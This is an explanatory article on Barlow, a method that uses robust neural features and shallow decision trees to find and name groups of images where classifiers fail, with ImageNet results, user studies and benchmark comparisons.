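# Barlow, a method for finding and explaining where image classifiers fail

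## What Barlow is for and the features it reads

Barlow is a method for finding groups of images on which an image classifier makes unusually many mistakes, and for describing each group by something a person can see, such as a missing buckle or a dog's collar. A classifier is a program that assigns an image one class from a fixed list, such as "purse", "goldfish" or "monastery". Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020) introduced Barlow in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* and tried it on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Barlow uses the internal measurements of a second neural network, trained to withstand deliberately misleading images, as a ready-made set of visual attributes.

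### The trouble with a single accuracy figure

Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of test images it gets right. If a model gets 950 of 1,000 right, its accuracy is 95% whether the 50 errors are scattered at random or 40 of them fall among 100 photographs taken at night. In the second case, the model gets 40% of the night photographs wrong.

One of Singla and colleagues' examples comes from a real study. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial systems that classify gender from a photograph of the face. Error rates reached 34.7% for women with darker skin but never exceeded 0.8% for men with lighter skin. The test sets then in use were unlikely to reveal this gap because people with lighter skin made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of another, so errors on everyone else had little effect on the average. To find it, Buolamwini and Gebru had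 to suspect in advance that the combination of skin type and gender mattered, then build a new dataset balanced on both.

With faces, that suspicion comes fairly easily. With purses or monasteries it is much less obvious what anyone should label.

Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz, who also worked on Barlow, had earlier presented a set of error-analysis tools called Pandora in *Towards Accountable AI* (2018). They applied it to a system that writes captions for photographs. Crowd workers listed the objects and activities that a good caption should mention. Pandora sorted the images into topics, such as snowboarding or kitchens, and trained a decision tree (a short chain of yes-or-no questions) for each topic to predict which captions would fail. Barlow also uses a decision tree, but without the workers' lists. Pandora could also use words that the captioning system detected in the image, but only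 because that system had a component that output words. An ordinary classifier goes from pixels to a class without producing anything as readable in between.

Singla and colleagues object to labels made by hand because collecting them is slow and expensive, and because the attributes a network picks up on can differ from the ones people would think of. The second problem seems more serious, since spending more on labels does not help if nobody thinks to label the relevant attribute.

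### Who made it

Sahil Singla, the first author, was a doctoral student at the University of Maryland and did the work as an intern at Microsoft Research in Redmond. The internship ran from June to August 2020, according to Singla's résumé. The other four authors, Besmira Nushi, Shital Shah, Ece Kamar and Eric Horvitz, were all at Microsoft Research. They released the paper in December 2020 and presented it at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, in June 2021.

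The acknowledgements thank Soheil Feizi, who is not an author, for feedback on the paper and throughout the project. Feizi was Singla's doctoral adviser, according to the Maryland library's record of Singla's dissertation, *Reliable Deep Learning* (2022), and the University of Maryland's *Soheil Feizi* page lists Feizi as an associate professor of computer science. The dissertation's abstract covers the Barlow work. Singla and Feizi later wrote papers together about spurious features, and those papers start from the same kind of network as Barlow.

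Barlow is named after the vision scientist Horace Barlow. It is unrelated to Barlow Twins, a 2021 technique for training image networks without labels.

### What a neural feature is

A neural network processes an image in layers, each of which computes a new set of numbers from the numbers in the layer before. The last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. Barlow reads the layer just before that, the penultimate layer. In a ResNet-50, the common 50-layer design that Singla and colleagues used, it holds 2,048 numbers. If $R_i(x)$ stands for the $i$-th of them when the input is image $x$, the score for class $c$ is a weighted sum:

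$$s_c(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{2048} w_{c,i}\,R_i(x) + b_c$$

The weights $w_{c,i}$ and the constant $b_c$ are fixed once training ends, so all the information the network uses to tell a purse from a plate in a given image is in those 2,048 numbers. Each number is a neural feature, the output of one unit. Barlow treats each feature as a detector for a visual attribute, such as a buckle, so a high value should mean that the attribute is in the image.

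Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) took pairs of unrelated images and altered one image in each pair until its penultimate-layer numbers nearly matched the other's. With a standard model, meaning one trained in the usual way, the altered image still looked almost the same as before. Two images with nothing visible in common could therefore have nearly the same neural features, which makes those features poorly suited to explaining to an engineer what went wrong.

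### Adversarial training

Barlow therefore takes its features from a robust model, a network trained on images that have been altered, within a set limit, to make it err. Its training solves this problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|x'-x\|_2\le\rho}\ \ell\big(h_\theta(x'),\,y\big)\right]$$

The network $h$ with weights $\theta$ receives an image $x'$, and the loss $\ell$ measures how badly its output fits the true class $y$. The maximum is taken over every altered image $x'$ whose distance from the original $x$ is at most $\rho$. This is the $l_2$ distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. The outer minimization chooses the weights that make this worst-case loss as small as possible on average over the data $D$. In practice, a program alternates between searching for a damaging alteration to each training image and adjusting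 the weights to reduce the loss on the altered version.

Barlow used a limit of $\rho = 3$, which allows only a small change. A ResNet-50 usually takes colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values. If these values run from 0 to 1, a change of size 3 spread evenly across them moves each by less than 0.008, or about two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses a toy problem to give an intuition for why resisting such tiny changes should make a network's features easier for people to recognise. The task is to guess a label of +1 or −1. One input feature agrees with the label 95% of the time, and a great many others each lean toward the right label by only a tiny amount, $\eta$. A classifier that averages all the weak features is right more than 99% of the time, so ordinary training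 will use them. But an adversary who can shift every feature by $2\eta$ makes the weak features lean toward the wrong label, and the classifier's accuracy drops below 1%. Training against the adversary produces a classifier that relies on the one strong feature and is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

On that account, standard models benefit from faint patterns that people would never notice, while robust models can't use them and have to rely on more noticeable features. Tsipras and colleagues ran experiments on real images that fit this account, though they describe the experiments as only exploratory. They plotted how strongly each pixel influenced a network's loss. The plots looked like noise for standard models but followed edges and other visible structure for robust ones.

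Engstrom and colleagues then picked one neural feature in the penultimate layer and changed an image step by step to push that feature as high as possible. In a robust model, this produced a recognisable pattern, such as stripes or red limbs, and the same feature produced the same pattern from different starting images and even from random noise. In a standard model, the image mostly stayed close to the original or turned into an abstract texture. Their main experiments used a reduced ImageNet with nine broad classes, and they report nearly identical results on the full dataset.

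Robust training reduces accuracy on unaltered images, though. On full ImageNet, their robust ResNet-50, trained with the same limit of 3, classified 57.90% of unaltered test images correctly, against 76.13% for the standard one. This matters less for Barlow because the robust network can only supply features while another model does the classifying.

The case for using robust features instead of standard ones rests largely on researchers' visual inspection of images. Singla and colleagues compared the two side by side for five classes (water jug, horned viper, tiger cat, tape player and overskirt) and judged the robust features much easier to interpret. They write that they did not test this comparison with human participants, but they did test whether crowd workers and engineers could make sense of the robust features alone.

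### Reading features off images

Each image goes through the robust model once, and the 2,048 values in the model's penultimate layer become one row of a table. This step requires no further training and no attribute labels. The model under inspection runs separately on the same images, and one more column records whether its prediction matched the true class.

The model that supplies the features need not be the model being inspected. In several of their analyses, Singla and colleagues used the robust ResNet-50 to explain the errors of a standard one, and they state that the features then describe the data and are not necessarily part of what the inspected model computes. Using a separate model lets Barlow examine any image classifier whose predictions are available, even if its internals are secret.

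It also limits what a finding shows. Suppose the errors on purses are concentrated where the buckle feature is low. This describes which purses the model gets wrong, but it does not establish that the model contains anything like a buckle detector, or that painting a buckle onto a failed image would fix the prediction. Purses without buckles may be harder for another reason, perhaps because they look more like wallets. Barlow's analysis is correlational, and the paper proposes causal studies as a next step, valuable in particular for debugging non-robust models with robust features. The problem is smaller when the robust model is itself the one being inspected, because its class scores are weighted sums of the features in the table, although a pattern in its errors is still only a correlation.

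Barlow can describe a group of failures only through attributes that the robust model has a feature for. If a standard model misclassifies images because of a fine texture of the kind that adversarial training teaches networks to ignore, the table may have no column for that texture. Singla and colleagues give an incomplete feature set as one reason why no analysis of this sort will account for every error.

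### Three ways to look at a feature

Each feature is a column of numbers with no name, so someone has to work out what it responds to, such as buckles for feature 1456. Barlow provides three kinds of picture to help with this.

The simplest visualization is a row of the most activating images, which are the six in the set with the highest values for the feature. These images often have several things in common. In one example from Singla and colleagues, they all contain sky, water and ground, and any of the three could be causing the high values.

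Heatmaps show where in each image a feature responds. In a ResNet-50, each feature in the penultimate layer is the average of a small grid of values, one for each region of the image. Barlow rescales this grid to run from 0 to 1, stretches it to the size of the image and lays it over the picture, with red for the strongest response. In the landscape example, the red falls on the ground, which is enough to identify what the feature detects. But the grid is coarse (seven by seven cells for an image of the usual size), and knowing where a feature responds is not always enough to tell which attribute it responds to. Another feature's heatmaps highlight a monkey's body in one image, its tail in the next and its face in a third, so the feature could be detecting any of these, or fur.

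Barlow handles such cases with the feature attack, which adapts the procedure of Engstrom and colleagues. Starting from one of the activating images, the attack uses gradient ascent, repeatedly making the small change to the pixels that would raise the feature fastest. The settings were 500 iterations with a step size of 1, and a limit of 500 on the total $l_2$ change. That limit is very loose, since two images of 224 by 224 pixels can be at most about 388 apart if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The attack can therefore exaggerate whatever the feature responds to until it is hard to miss. In the monkey pictures, limbs and a tail against a green background became stronger, and the authors concluded that the feature responds to limbs and tail.

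Even then, the name is a person's interpretation of the pictures, and a single name is sometimes not enough. One feature tied to errors on the titi, a small South American monkey, is labeled "brown color, green background" in the paper. This label describes both the animal and its surroundings, and the three views cannot separate the two if the unit responds to both.

### Two kinds of failure

Once a feature has a name, the next step is to ask how it relates to the class. Singla and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure. A spurious correlation involves a feature that is causally unrelated to the class but tends to appear alongside it. For example, food often appears on plates, but a model should still recognize an empty plate. An overemphasized feature is causally related to the class, but the model gives it too much weight, gives too little weight to other relevant features, and fails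 when it is absent. In their example, the standard model they examined made mistakes more often on purses without a buckle.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. For Rhodesian ridgebacks, a breed of dog, the feature Barlow identified was a collar, which is not part of the dog, so the paper suggests adding pictures of ridgebacks without collars to the training set. For purses, it suggests masking the buckle in training images so that the model has to learn from the rest of the bag.

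A person has to decide which kind a case is, because Barlow does not. The numbers are little help, since a rise in errors looks the same whether the missing feature is a collar or a buckle. The paper says that this decision, like the choice of remedy, depends on human expertise. The decision is not always easy. Plenty of purses have no buckle, and the paper's introduction lists the buckle among features causally related to the class, while a later passage calls it "correlated, not causal". Calling a feature "overemphasized" is also a claim about the model's inner workings, which Barlow's evidence can suggest but not confirm when the features come from a different network.

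## How Barlow turns errors into short rules

Once the table of neural features is filled in, Barlow looks for features whose values correlate with the inspected model's errors. Singla and colleagues took inspiration from Fault Tree Analysis, a safety engineering technique that traces a breakdown to the combination of conditions behind it. As an example of the result they want, they imagine a traffic-light detector whose error rate is 20% higher in rainy weather and low light. Engineers are meant to use such rules to decide where to look, rather than to predict whether the model will fail on a particular image, and this affects how the rules should be scored.

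### Growing a small tree

Barlow analyzes one class at a time and can group the images for a class in two ways. Label grouping takes every image whose true class is, say, goldfish, so the errors in the group are misses. Prediction grouping takes every image that the model classifies as goldfish, so the errors are false alarms. A goldfish that the model classifies as an orange is a miss for goldfish and a false alarm for orange. Barlow can also analyze other groups, such as images from two classes that the model often confuses.

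Each image $x$ in the group gets an error mark $E(x)$, which is 1 if the model got the image wrong and 0 if it got it right. Barlow then calculates the mutual information between this mark and each feature $F_i$:

$$I(E;F_i)=\sum_{e\in\{0,1\}}\int p(e,f)\,\log_2\frac{p(e,f)}{p(e)\,p(f)}\,df$$

Here $p(e,f)$ is how often the mark $e$ and the feature value $f$ occur together, and $p(e)$ and $p(f)$ are how often each occurs overall. If errors are equally common at every value of the feature, the fraction is always 1, its logarithm is 0, and the feature carries no information about errors. The more the error rate varies with the feature, the higher the mutual information, whether errors are more common at high values or low ones. Barlow keeps the 20 features with the highest mutual information. Because it scores each feature alone, it can discard two features that matter only in combination.

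Barlow then fits a decision tree to those 20 features. The tree splits the images into two sets by whether one feature is below a threshold, using the feature and threshold that give the most information about the error mark. It can split each set again in the same way, up to three levels deep. The tree therefore has at most eight final sets, called leaves, and each rule has at most three conditions.

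Singla and colleagues give several reasons for keeping the trees small. Good splits are hard to find among thousands of features, which is also why they first cut the list to 20. Failures differ a lot from class to class, so each class gets its own tree. Psychological studies suggest that people can hold only a few pieces of information in mind at once, so a rule with ten conditions would be hard to use. Small trees also keep a reasonable number of images in each leaf. A typical ImageNet class has about 1,300 images, so eight leaves would average roughly 160 each. However, later tests with planted errors showed that a shallow tree can miss failures that take more conditions to describe.

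### Scoring the leaves

Let $S$ be all the images in the group under analysis and $C$ any part of it, such as a leaf. Barlow uses three basic measures, the error rate (ER), the error coverage (EC) and the base error rate (BER):

$$\mathrm{ER}(C)=\frac{\sum_{x\in C}E(x)}{|C|}\qquad \mathrm{EC}(C)=\frac{\sum_{x\in C}E(x)}{\sum_{x\in S}E(x)}\qquad \mathrm{BER}=\mathrm{ER}(S)$$

The error rate is the share of the leaf's images that the model gets wrong. The error coverage is the share of all the group's errors that fall in the leaf. Barlow reports a leaf as a failure mode if

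$$\mathrm{ER}(C)>\mathrm{BER}+\delta\quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{EC}(C)>\tau$$

The user chooses both thresholds. In their test across all ImageNet classes, Singla and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.1 and $\tau$ to 0.2, so a leaf's error rate had to be at least ten percentage points higher than the whole group's, and the leaf had to contain more than a fifth of the group's errors. Both conditions are needed because a leaf with only two images, both misclassified, has an error rate of 100% but hardly matters, while the whole group contains every error but doesn't show which kinds of images the classifier gets wrong.

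Precision (the share of images flagged as errors that are errors) and recall (the share of errors that are flagged) are the usual measures of a decision tree, but they don't work here because a leaf ordinarily predicts whatever is true of most of its images. In an example from the paper, the base error rate is 0.2 and one of the tree's two leaves has an error rate of 0.454. Most images in each leaf are classified correctly, so the tree predicts "correct" for all of them, and Singla and colleagues put its precision and recall at zero. Yet the first leaf's error rate is more than twice the base rate, and the example's figures imply that this leaf holds half of all the errors in 22% of the images.

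They therefore define a different score, the average leaf error rate (ALER) of a tree $T$:

$$\mathrm{ALER}(T)=\sum_{l\,\in\,\text{leaves}(T)}\mathrm{ER}(C_l)\times \mathrm{EC}(C_l)$$

Each leaf's error rate counts in proportion to the share of errors it holds. In effect, ALER answers this question: for an error picked at random, how high is the error rate in its leaf, on average? In the example it is 0.291, well above the base rate of 0.2. A single leaf's contribution to the sum is its importance value:

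$$\mathrm{IV}(C_l)=\mathrm{ER}(C_l)\times \mathrm{EC}(C_l)$$

Barlow ranks leaves by this number, which favors leaves that both err often and account for many of the errors.

Domino, a later software package that includes a version of Barlow, avoids the problem with precision and recall in another way. It gives errors extra weight so that together they count as much as the correct cases. A leaf then predicts failure whenever its error rate exceeds the base rate, so the 0.454 leaf would no longer score zero. Domino still ranks leaves by importance value, but by default it keeps 128 features instead of 20.

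### The purse example

For images labeled "purse", the standard ResNet-50 has a base error rate of 0.3085. The tree splits once, on the buckle feature. When that feature is below 0.3641, the error rate rises to 0.4179, and the leaf has an error coverage of 0.6409. Assuming 1,300 purse images, the approximate counts are as follows.

| Leaf | Images | Errors | ER | EC | Importance value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
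| Buckle feature below 0.3641 | 615 | 257 | 0.418 | 0.641 | 0.268 |
| Buckle feature at or above 0.3641 | 685 | 144 | 0.210 | 0.359 | 0.075 |
| All purses | 1,300 | 401 | 0.3085 | 1 | ALER 0.343 |

The two importance values add up to 0.343, which matches the paper's 0.3433. The paper gives the error increase as 10.94%, meaning percentage points above the rate for all purses. But that rate also covers the purses without a visible buckle. The model errs about twice as often on these purses as on those in the other leaf, 42% against 21%.

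The rule is still a poor predictor of individual errors. Before the split, the uncertainty about whether the model gets a given purse wrong is 0.891 bits, where a fair coin toss is 1 bit. Knowing which leaf the purse falls in removes about 0.037 bits, or 4% of that. The model classifies more than half of the purses in the "no buckle" leaf correctly, and more than a third of its errors are in the other leaf. An engineer would learn only that something about the "no buckle" half of the purses deserves attention.

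### What the average leaf error rate can show

Singla and colleagues prove a simple property of ALER: if it equals $q$, at least one leaf has an error rate of $q$ or more. This holds because ALER is a weighted average, and an average can't be larger than every number that goes into it. (The paper attributes it to each weight being at most 1, which isn't enough. The weights also have to add up to 1, and they do, since every error falls in exactly one leaf.)

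They then subtract the base error rate and use ALER − BER to measure how much the tree explains. This difference can never be negative. If leaf $l$ has $n_l$ images and $e_l$ errors, out of $n$ images and $e$ errors in total, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathrm{ALER}(T)=\frac{1}{e}\sum_l\frac{e_l^2}{n_l}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{e}\cdot\frac{\left(\sum_l e_l\right)^2}{\sum_l n_l}=\frac{e}{n}=\mathrm{BER}$$

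The two sides are equal only if every leaf has the same error rate. The same inequality applies within a single leaf, so even a meaningless split can never lower ALER. The paper's comparison of trees of depth 1 and depth 3 by this score therefore favors the deeper trees from the start.

If someone divided the 1,300 purses into eight groups at random, ALER would exceed the base error rate by about 0.4 percentage points on average, which is small next to the 3.5 points gained from the single buckle question. But a decision tree picks the best-looking thresholds from many candidates, after Barlow has already picked the best-looking features from 2,048, so some of the gain will be luck that a fresh set of images would not repeat.

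The usual check for this is to grow the tree on some images and measure its leaves on others. Domino's usage example similarly finds its groups on validation images and applies them to test images. Singla and colleagues don't mention holding out images for their trees. For purses this probably makes little difference, because the 21-point gap between the leaves is about eight times its standard error, which is too large for a lucky search to explain. The results for small leaves at depth 3 are more doubtful.

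### What Barlow found in ImageNet

Singla and colleagues looked for failure modes in ImageNet's training set, which has about 1,300 images per class, instead of its validation set, which has 50. With 50 purses and the same error rate, there would be only about 15 errors, too few to divide among several leaves. However, the inspected network had already been trained on these images. Its errors are on pictures it still gets wrong after being shown the intended answer, and they may differ from its errors on new photographs. The researchers acknowledge that the failure modes may vary with the choice of benchmark.

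The published examples for the standard ResNet-50 all come from trees with a single question. In this selection, the last column gives the rise over the base error rate in percentage points.

| Class and grouping | Condition | BER | ER in leaf | EC | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monastery, by label | little greenery | 0.386 | 0.635 | 0.354 | 24.84 |
| Tiger cat, by label | no close-up of a face | 0.497 | 0.875 | 0.446 | 37.85 |
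| Baseball, by label | no stitch pattern | 0.107 | 0.303 | 0.971 | 19.65 |
| Maillot, by label | water present | 0.659 | 0.756 | 0.482 | 9.72 |
| Syringe, by prediction | no measurement marks | 0.202 | 0.352 | 0.489 | 14.99 |
| Rhodesian ridgeback, by prediction | no collar | 0.209 | 0.318 | 0.456 | 10.91 |

The model misclassifies about 63% of monasteries with little greenery around them and 32% of the rest. It may have learned to rely on trees and lawns, or monasteries in towns may look more like churches or palaces. The rule fits both explanations because it shows only that little greenery and errors occur together.

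The ridgeback result is harder to interpret. It comes from prediction grouping, so the errors are other animals or objects that the model called ridgebacks. About 32% of its ridgeback predictions are wrong when the collar feature is low, and 16% when it is high. If the model took a collar as evidence for a ridgeback, one would expect it to mislabel other dogs with collars, making errors more common when the feature is high, which is the opposite of what Barlow found. The suggested remedy is to add training pictures of ridgebacks without collars. That would more directly address ridgebacks that the model misses, which this rule doesn't describe.

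The paper's opening figure uses maillots, which are close-fitting swimsuits or leotards, as an example of a failure mode. Their error rate rises by 9.72 points, just short of the ten-point minimum in the paper's own test across classes. Water also explains little of the error, because the model gets about 59% of maillots wrong even when the water feature is low.

The test across classes better shows how often Barlow finds something. For each of the 1,000 classes, Singla and colleagues took the leaf with the highest importance value and checked whether it met both conditions, with $\delta$ at 0.1 and $\tau$ at 0.2. The table gives the share of classes where it did.

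| Model inspected | Grouping | Depth 1 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | by label | 59.6% | 90.0% |
| Standard | by prediction | 21.1% | 64.9% |
| Robust | by label | 97.7% | 89.9% |
| Robust | by prediction | 78.7% | 80.4% |

With one question per tree, Barlow found a qualifying leaf for most classes when analyzing the standard model's misses, but for only about one class in five when analyzing its false alarms. Three-level trees raised the share of classes with a qualifying leaf considerably for the standard model. They lowered it for the robust model's misses, probably because more leaves mean fewer errors in each, so the top leaf more often fails the coverage condition. A class can also fail the test even though a lower-ranked leaf would have passed. Because $\delta$ is a fixed number of percentage points, classes with few errors have more difficulty passing. At a base error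 rate of 2%, a leaf's error rate must be more than six times that of the whole class. Barlow cannot analyze a class on which the model makes no errors.

The robust model scores higher at depth 1 because it computes its class scores from the features in Barlow's table. A low value for a feature with a large weight for "purse" therefore lowers the purse score and makes a miss more likely. The standard model's class scores have no such direct link to the table. The choice of model can also change the explanation. For the robust model's errors on purses, the paper's top feature is "strings", not "buckle".

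Singla and colleagues call the robust model's advantage intuitive for this reason. They report that it persists when they compare classes with similar base error rates, and they treat it as another reason to use robust models in practice, since such models may be easier to debug. That seems a generous reading, because the comparison describes the robust model's errors with its own features and the other model's errors with features borrowed from the robust one. The result shows that Barlow works better on a robust model, but it doesn't establish whether the robust model's failures are simpler in themselves.

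### Failures that may be faulty labels

Barlow counts an error whenever the model's prediction differs from ImageNet's label, so it depends on the label being right, which is doubtful for some of the classes above.

ImageNet has two classes called "maillot". *Confident Learning* (2019), which presents a method for finding label errors, noted the duplicate after applying the method to the training set. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) gives their definitions: one is tights for dancers or gymnasts, and the other is a woman's one-piece bathing suit. Singla and colleagues write only "maillot", which could mean either class. A model will often pick the "wrong" one of two nearly identical classes, which could explain much of the 66% base error rate. If Singla and colleagues mean the dancers' class, water in the image is a sensible reason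 for the model to choose the bathing-suit class.

The tiger cat class has a worse problem. Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with text, on the training images labeled "tiger cat". It classified 57.2% of them as tabby cats, 23.8% as tigers, and only 6.9% as tiger cats. Tabby cat is a separate ImageNet class with an overlapping definition. Some of these mismatches could be OpenCLIP's errors, but it correctly classified 99.2% of the images in the tiger class, and Kisel and colleagues take the 23.8% as an estimate of the share of "tiger cat" images that really show tigers.

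Barlow's leaf for the tiger cat class contains the images without a close-up of a face. It holds about 25% of the class, which is close to the estimated share of tigers, and the standard model misclassifies 88% of those images. The similar size doesn't prove that the leaf consists of tigers, and Singla and colleagues do not examine the possibility. But if many of the images do show tigers, the model was right to call them tigers, and the remedy is to correct the labels instead of training on more pictures of cats.

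More recent work suggests that such problems are common. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabeled ImageNet's validation set and found about 12% of the original labels incorrect. A third of the images contained objects from more than one class, so a model could correctly name an object in the image and still be marked wrong. They list swimsuit and maillot as near-synonyms and confirm that "tiger cat" contains tabbies, tigers and small wild cats called oncillas. Barlow used the training set, which their figures do not cover. In a narrower check of that set, reported in *Confident Learning*, people reviewed 500 images that the paper's method had flagged and found that 58% had a wrong label, more than one valid label or a badly defined class.

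The rules can still be useful. A leaf full of mislabeled tigers is worth finding, and an engineer could spot them in Barlow's visualizations, which include randomly chosen failures from the leaf. But the rule would still read "no close-up of a face", and someone who relied on the rule alone would probably start collecting the wrong pictures.

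## How Barlow fared with people and against planted errors

An engineer who acts on a Barlow rule relies on a name that someone gave to a neural feature after looking at pictures of it. Singla and colleagues ran two studies of whether people can supply such names, one with crowd workers and one with engineers. A team at Carnegie Mellon University later planted known errors in classifiers to test whether Barlow finds the right groups of images.

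### What crowd workers made of the features

The crowd workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. For each of Barlow's two ways of grouping images, Singla and colleagues ranked classes by the robust ResNet-50's error rate and picked 60, with 20 each from the top, middle and bottom. For each class, they visualized the ten features that carried the most information about errors, making 1,200 visualizations in total. Each visualization showed the images that most activated the feature, along with heatmaps and feature attacks. Nearly every visualization received answers from five different workers, and 312 workers gave 5,971 answers overall.

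Workers described the feature in at most three words and again in at most 15, then rated how easy it was to understand and how confident they felt. Both ratings averaged above 3 for more than 800 of the 1,200 features. Asked which view was most useful, workers chose the heatmap in 43.18% of answers, the feature attack in 17.67%, both in 32.14% and "none" in 7%. "None" won the majority vote for only about 11 features. Singla and colleagues expect engineers to do better because crowd workers don't debug models professionally.

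These ratings measure how sure the workers felt, but workers can be sure of different things, so Singla and colleagues also compared the workers' written descriptions. They used Word2Vec, which represents words as lists of numbers so that words with similar meanings get similar lists, and averaged the similarity over every pair of workers. A score of 1 means the same meaning and 0 means unrelated.

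One feature in Singla and colleagues' list of easy examples came from images that the model classified as "scuba diver". The five short descriptions of it were "tube or human", "glowing faces", "black", "monkey-like" and "square face", and their similarity score was 0.0. An exact zero is odd because two of the descriptions mention faces, but the five clearly don't agree. The longer descriptions scored 0.38. Short descriptions of a greenhouse feature, such as "plant" and "leafy greens", were much more similar, with a score of 0.41.

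The list has five easy features and five difficult ones. The published scores for short descriptions average 0.24 for the easy features and 0.21 for the difficult ones. For long descriptions, both averages are 0.42. In this small set, workers agreed hardly any better on the features they found easy. Ten selected examples are weak evidence, though, and two people may describe different parts of the same thing.

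In a later and much larger experiment, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, showed more than 1,900 crowd workers pictures that illustrate what a single unit responds to. The workers then had to predict which of two new photographs activates the unit more strongly, so guessing would give 50%. With real photographs as illustrations, they scored about 80% across nine models, and the differences between models were mostly not significant. Synthetic pictures, made by gradient ascent like Barlow's feature attacks, helped less for every model. They helped substantially more for a robust ResNet-50 than for a standard one, which supports Barlow's use of a robust model for feature attacks.

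But scores fell sharply when the two photographs were less extreme examples. This could be a problem for Barlow, because its thresholds often fall in the middle of a feature's range. Someone who recognizes the most buckle-like images may still not know which side of the purse rule's threshold an ordinary purse falls on. The experiment drew its units from many layers, while Barlow uses only the penultimate one, so the result may not apply exactly to Barlow.

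### Fourteen practitioners at Microsoft

The engineers in the other study all worked at Microsoft and had applied machine learning to images. In a one-hour session, each imagined being on a team that was about to deploy a robust ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and wanted to know where it fails. Each examined two cases. A case was one class under one grouping, with a tree two levels deep. Singla and colleagues drew the first case from five whose main features crowd workers had rated easy to describe, to ease participants in, and picked the second at random.

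All 14 participants could describe the features in at least one case, and ten could in both. The random case is the fairer test, and at least ten people succeeded on it. The other four had trouble with features that combined two things, such as sky and wires, or couldn't tell how an image's appearance related to the feature's value. They wanted more than the five example images they had.

Participants also noticed features that looked wrong for the task. One objected that a feature tied to seat belts looked like a hair detector. Another suspected that the model recognized water jugs only in professional photographs or against a clean background. When asked what they would do about the errors, participants most often chose to collect more data (15 times), ahead of changing the model's architecture (12) and correcting labels (9). One participant wanted to check whether most tiger cats in the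 training data had green backgrounds and, if so, add more varied photographs. Correcting labels would probably have been a better first step, since many "tiger cat" images seem to show tigers or tabbies.

In a private survey afterwards, ten participants strongly agreed that they had learned something new, but only two strongly agreed that the features were easy to understand.

It is hard to say how much Barlow contributed to any of this. No participant used a competing tool, or even a plain folder of misclassified images, for comparison. Nobody tested whether a remedy reduced the errors. The engineers inspected only the robust model, so they never tried the harder job of explaining a standard one. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) point out in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* that the study did not check whether the participants' explanations were correct.

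### Planting errors to see who finds them

Nobody has a complete list of an ordinary classifier's failure modes, so nobody can count how many a method missed. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues avoided this problem in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022, revised 2023) with SpotCheck, a test that generates simple pictures and trains models to fail on chosen groups of them.

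The pictures contain squares, rectangles, circles or text in different colours, sizes and textures, and the model classifies each picture by whether it contains a square. Plumb and colleagues chose a group, such as pictures with a speckled background, a blue striped square and some text, and gave every training picture in it the wrong label. The trained model then got nearly every picture in that group, its blindspot, wrong and about 99% of other pictures right. They made 100 such models with one to three blindspots each, and defined each blindspot by a combination of five to seven attributes.

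Each method received correctly labeled pictures of squares that were not in the model's training data, and could return up to ten groups of pictures. Plumb and colleagues counted a group as belonging to a blindspot if at least 80% of the group's pictures came from that blindspot. They counted a blindspot as found if the groups belonging to it together contained at least 80% of the blindspot's pictures. The discovery rate is the share of a model's blindspots that a method finds. The false discovery rate is the share of returned groups that belong to no blindspot.

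They compared Barlow with three other methods:

- Spotlight, from *The Spotlight* (2021), searches the inspected model's internal features for regions where its loss is high.
- Domino, from *Domino* (2022), clusters images by their features in CLIP, an image-and-text model like OpenCLIP, and takes the labels and predictions into account as it does so.
- PlaneSpot, which Plumb and colleagues designed themselves, compresses the inspected model's features into a two-dimensional map and clusters the images by their position on it and the model's confidence.

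They then planted blindspots in models that classify real photographs. With COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, the models had to detect animals, vehicles or furniture. A blindspot might be "zebras" or "elephants with people". With OpenImages, another photograph collection, the models had to tell birds from other animals, and each blindspot was one kind of bird. The table gives the average discovery rates.

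| Test | Group purity / coverage required | Barlow | Spotlight | Domino | PlaneSpot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic pictures | 80% / 80% | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| COCO | 50% / 50% | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| OpenImages | 50% / 30% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

Numbers are comparable only within a row, because Plumb and colleagues relaxed the requirements for photographs. Barlow came last in every row. PlaneSpot's inventors ran the test, so its first place should be treated with some caution, but Barlow also did worse than two methods from other groups. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) also gives 0.43 for Barlow, with the same standard error, so this looks like the original result repeated rather than a second test.

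Barlow did better on false discoveries. Its rate on the synthetic images was 0.03, close to PlaneSpot's 0.02 and below Domino's 0.07 and Spotlight's 0.09. But this average leaves out every model for which a method found no blindspots, and that probably helps Barlow more often than the others.

### Why three questions were not enough

The 0.43 comes from a much deeper tree than Singla and colleagues proposed. Plumb and colleagues first tuned each method on 20 other models. For Barlow they varied the tree's maximum depth:

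| Maximum depth | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery rate | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.48 |

Allowing a twelfth level changed nothing, so they used 11. With the original limit of three, Barlow found only 7% of the blindspots.

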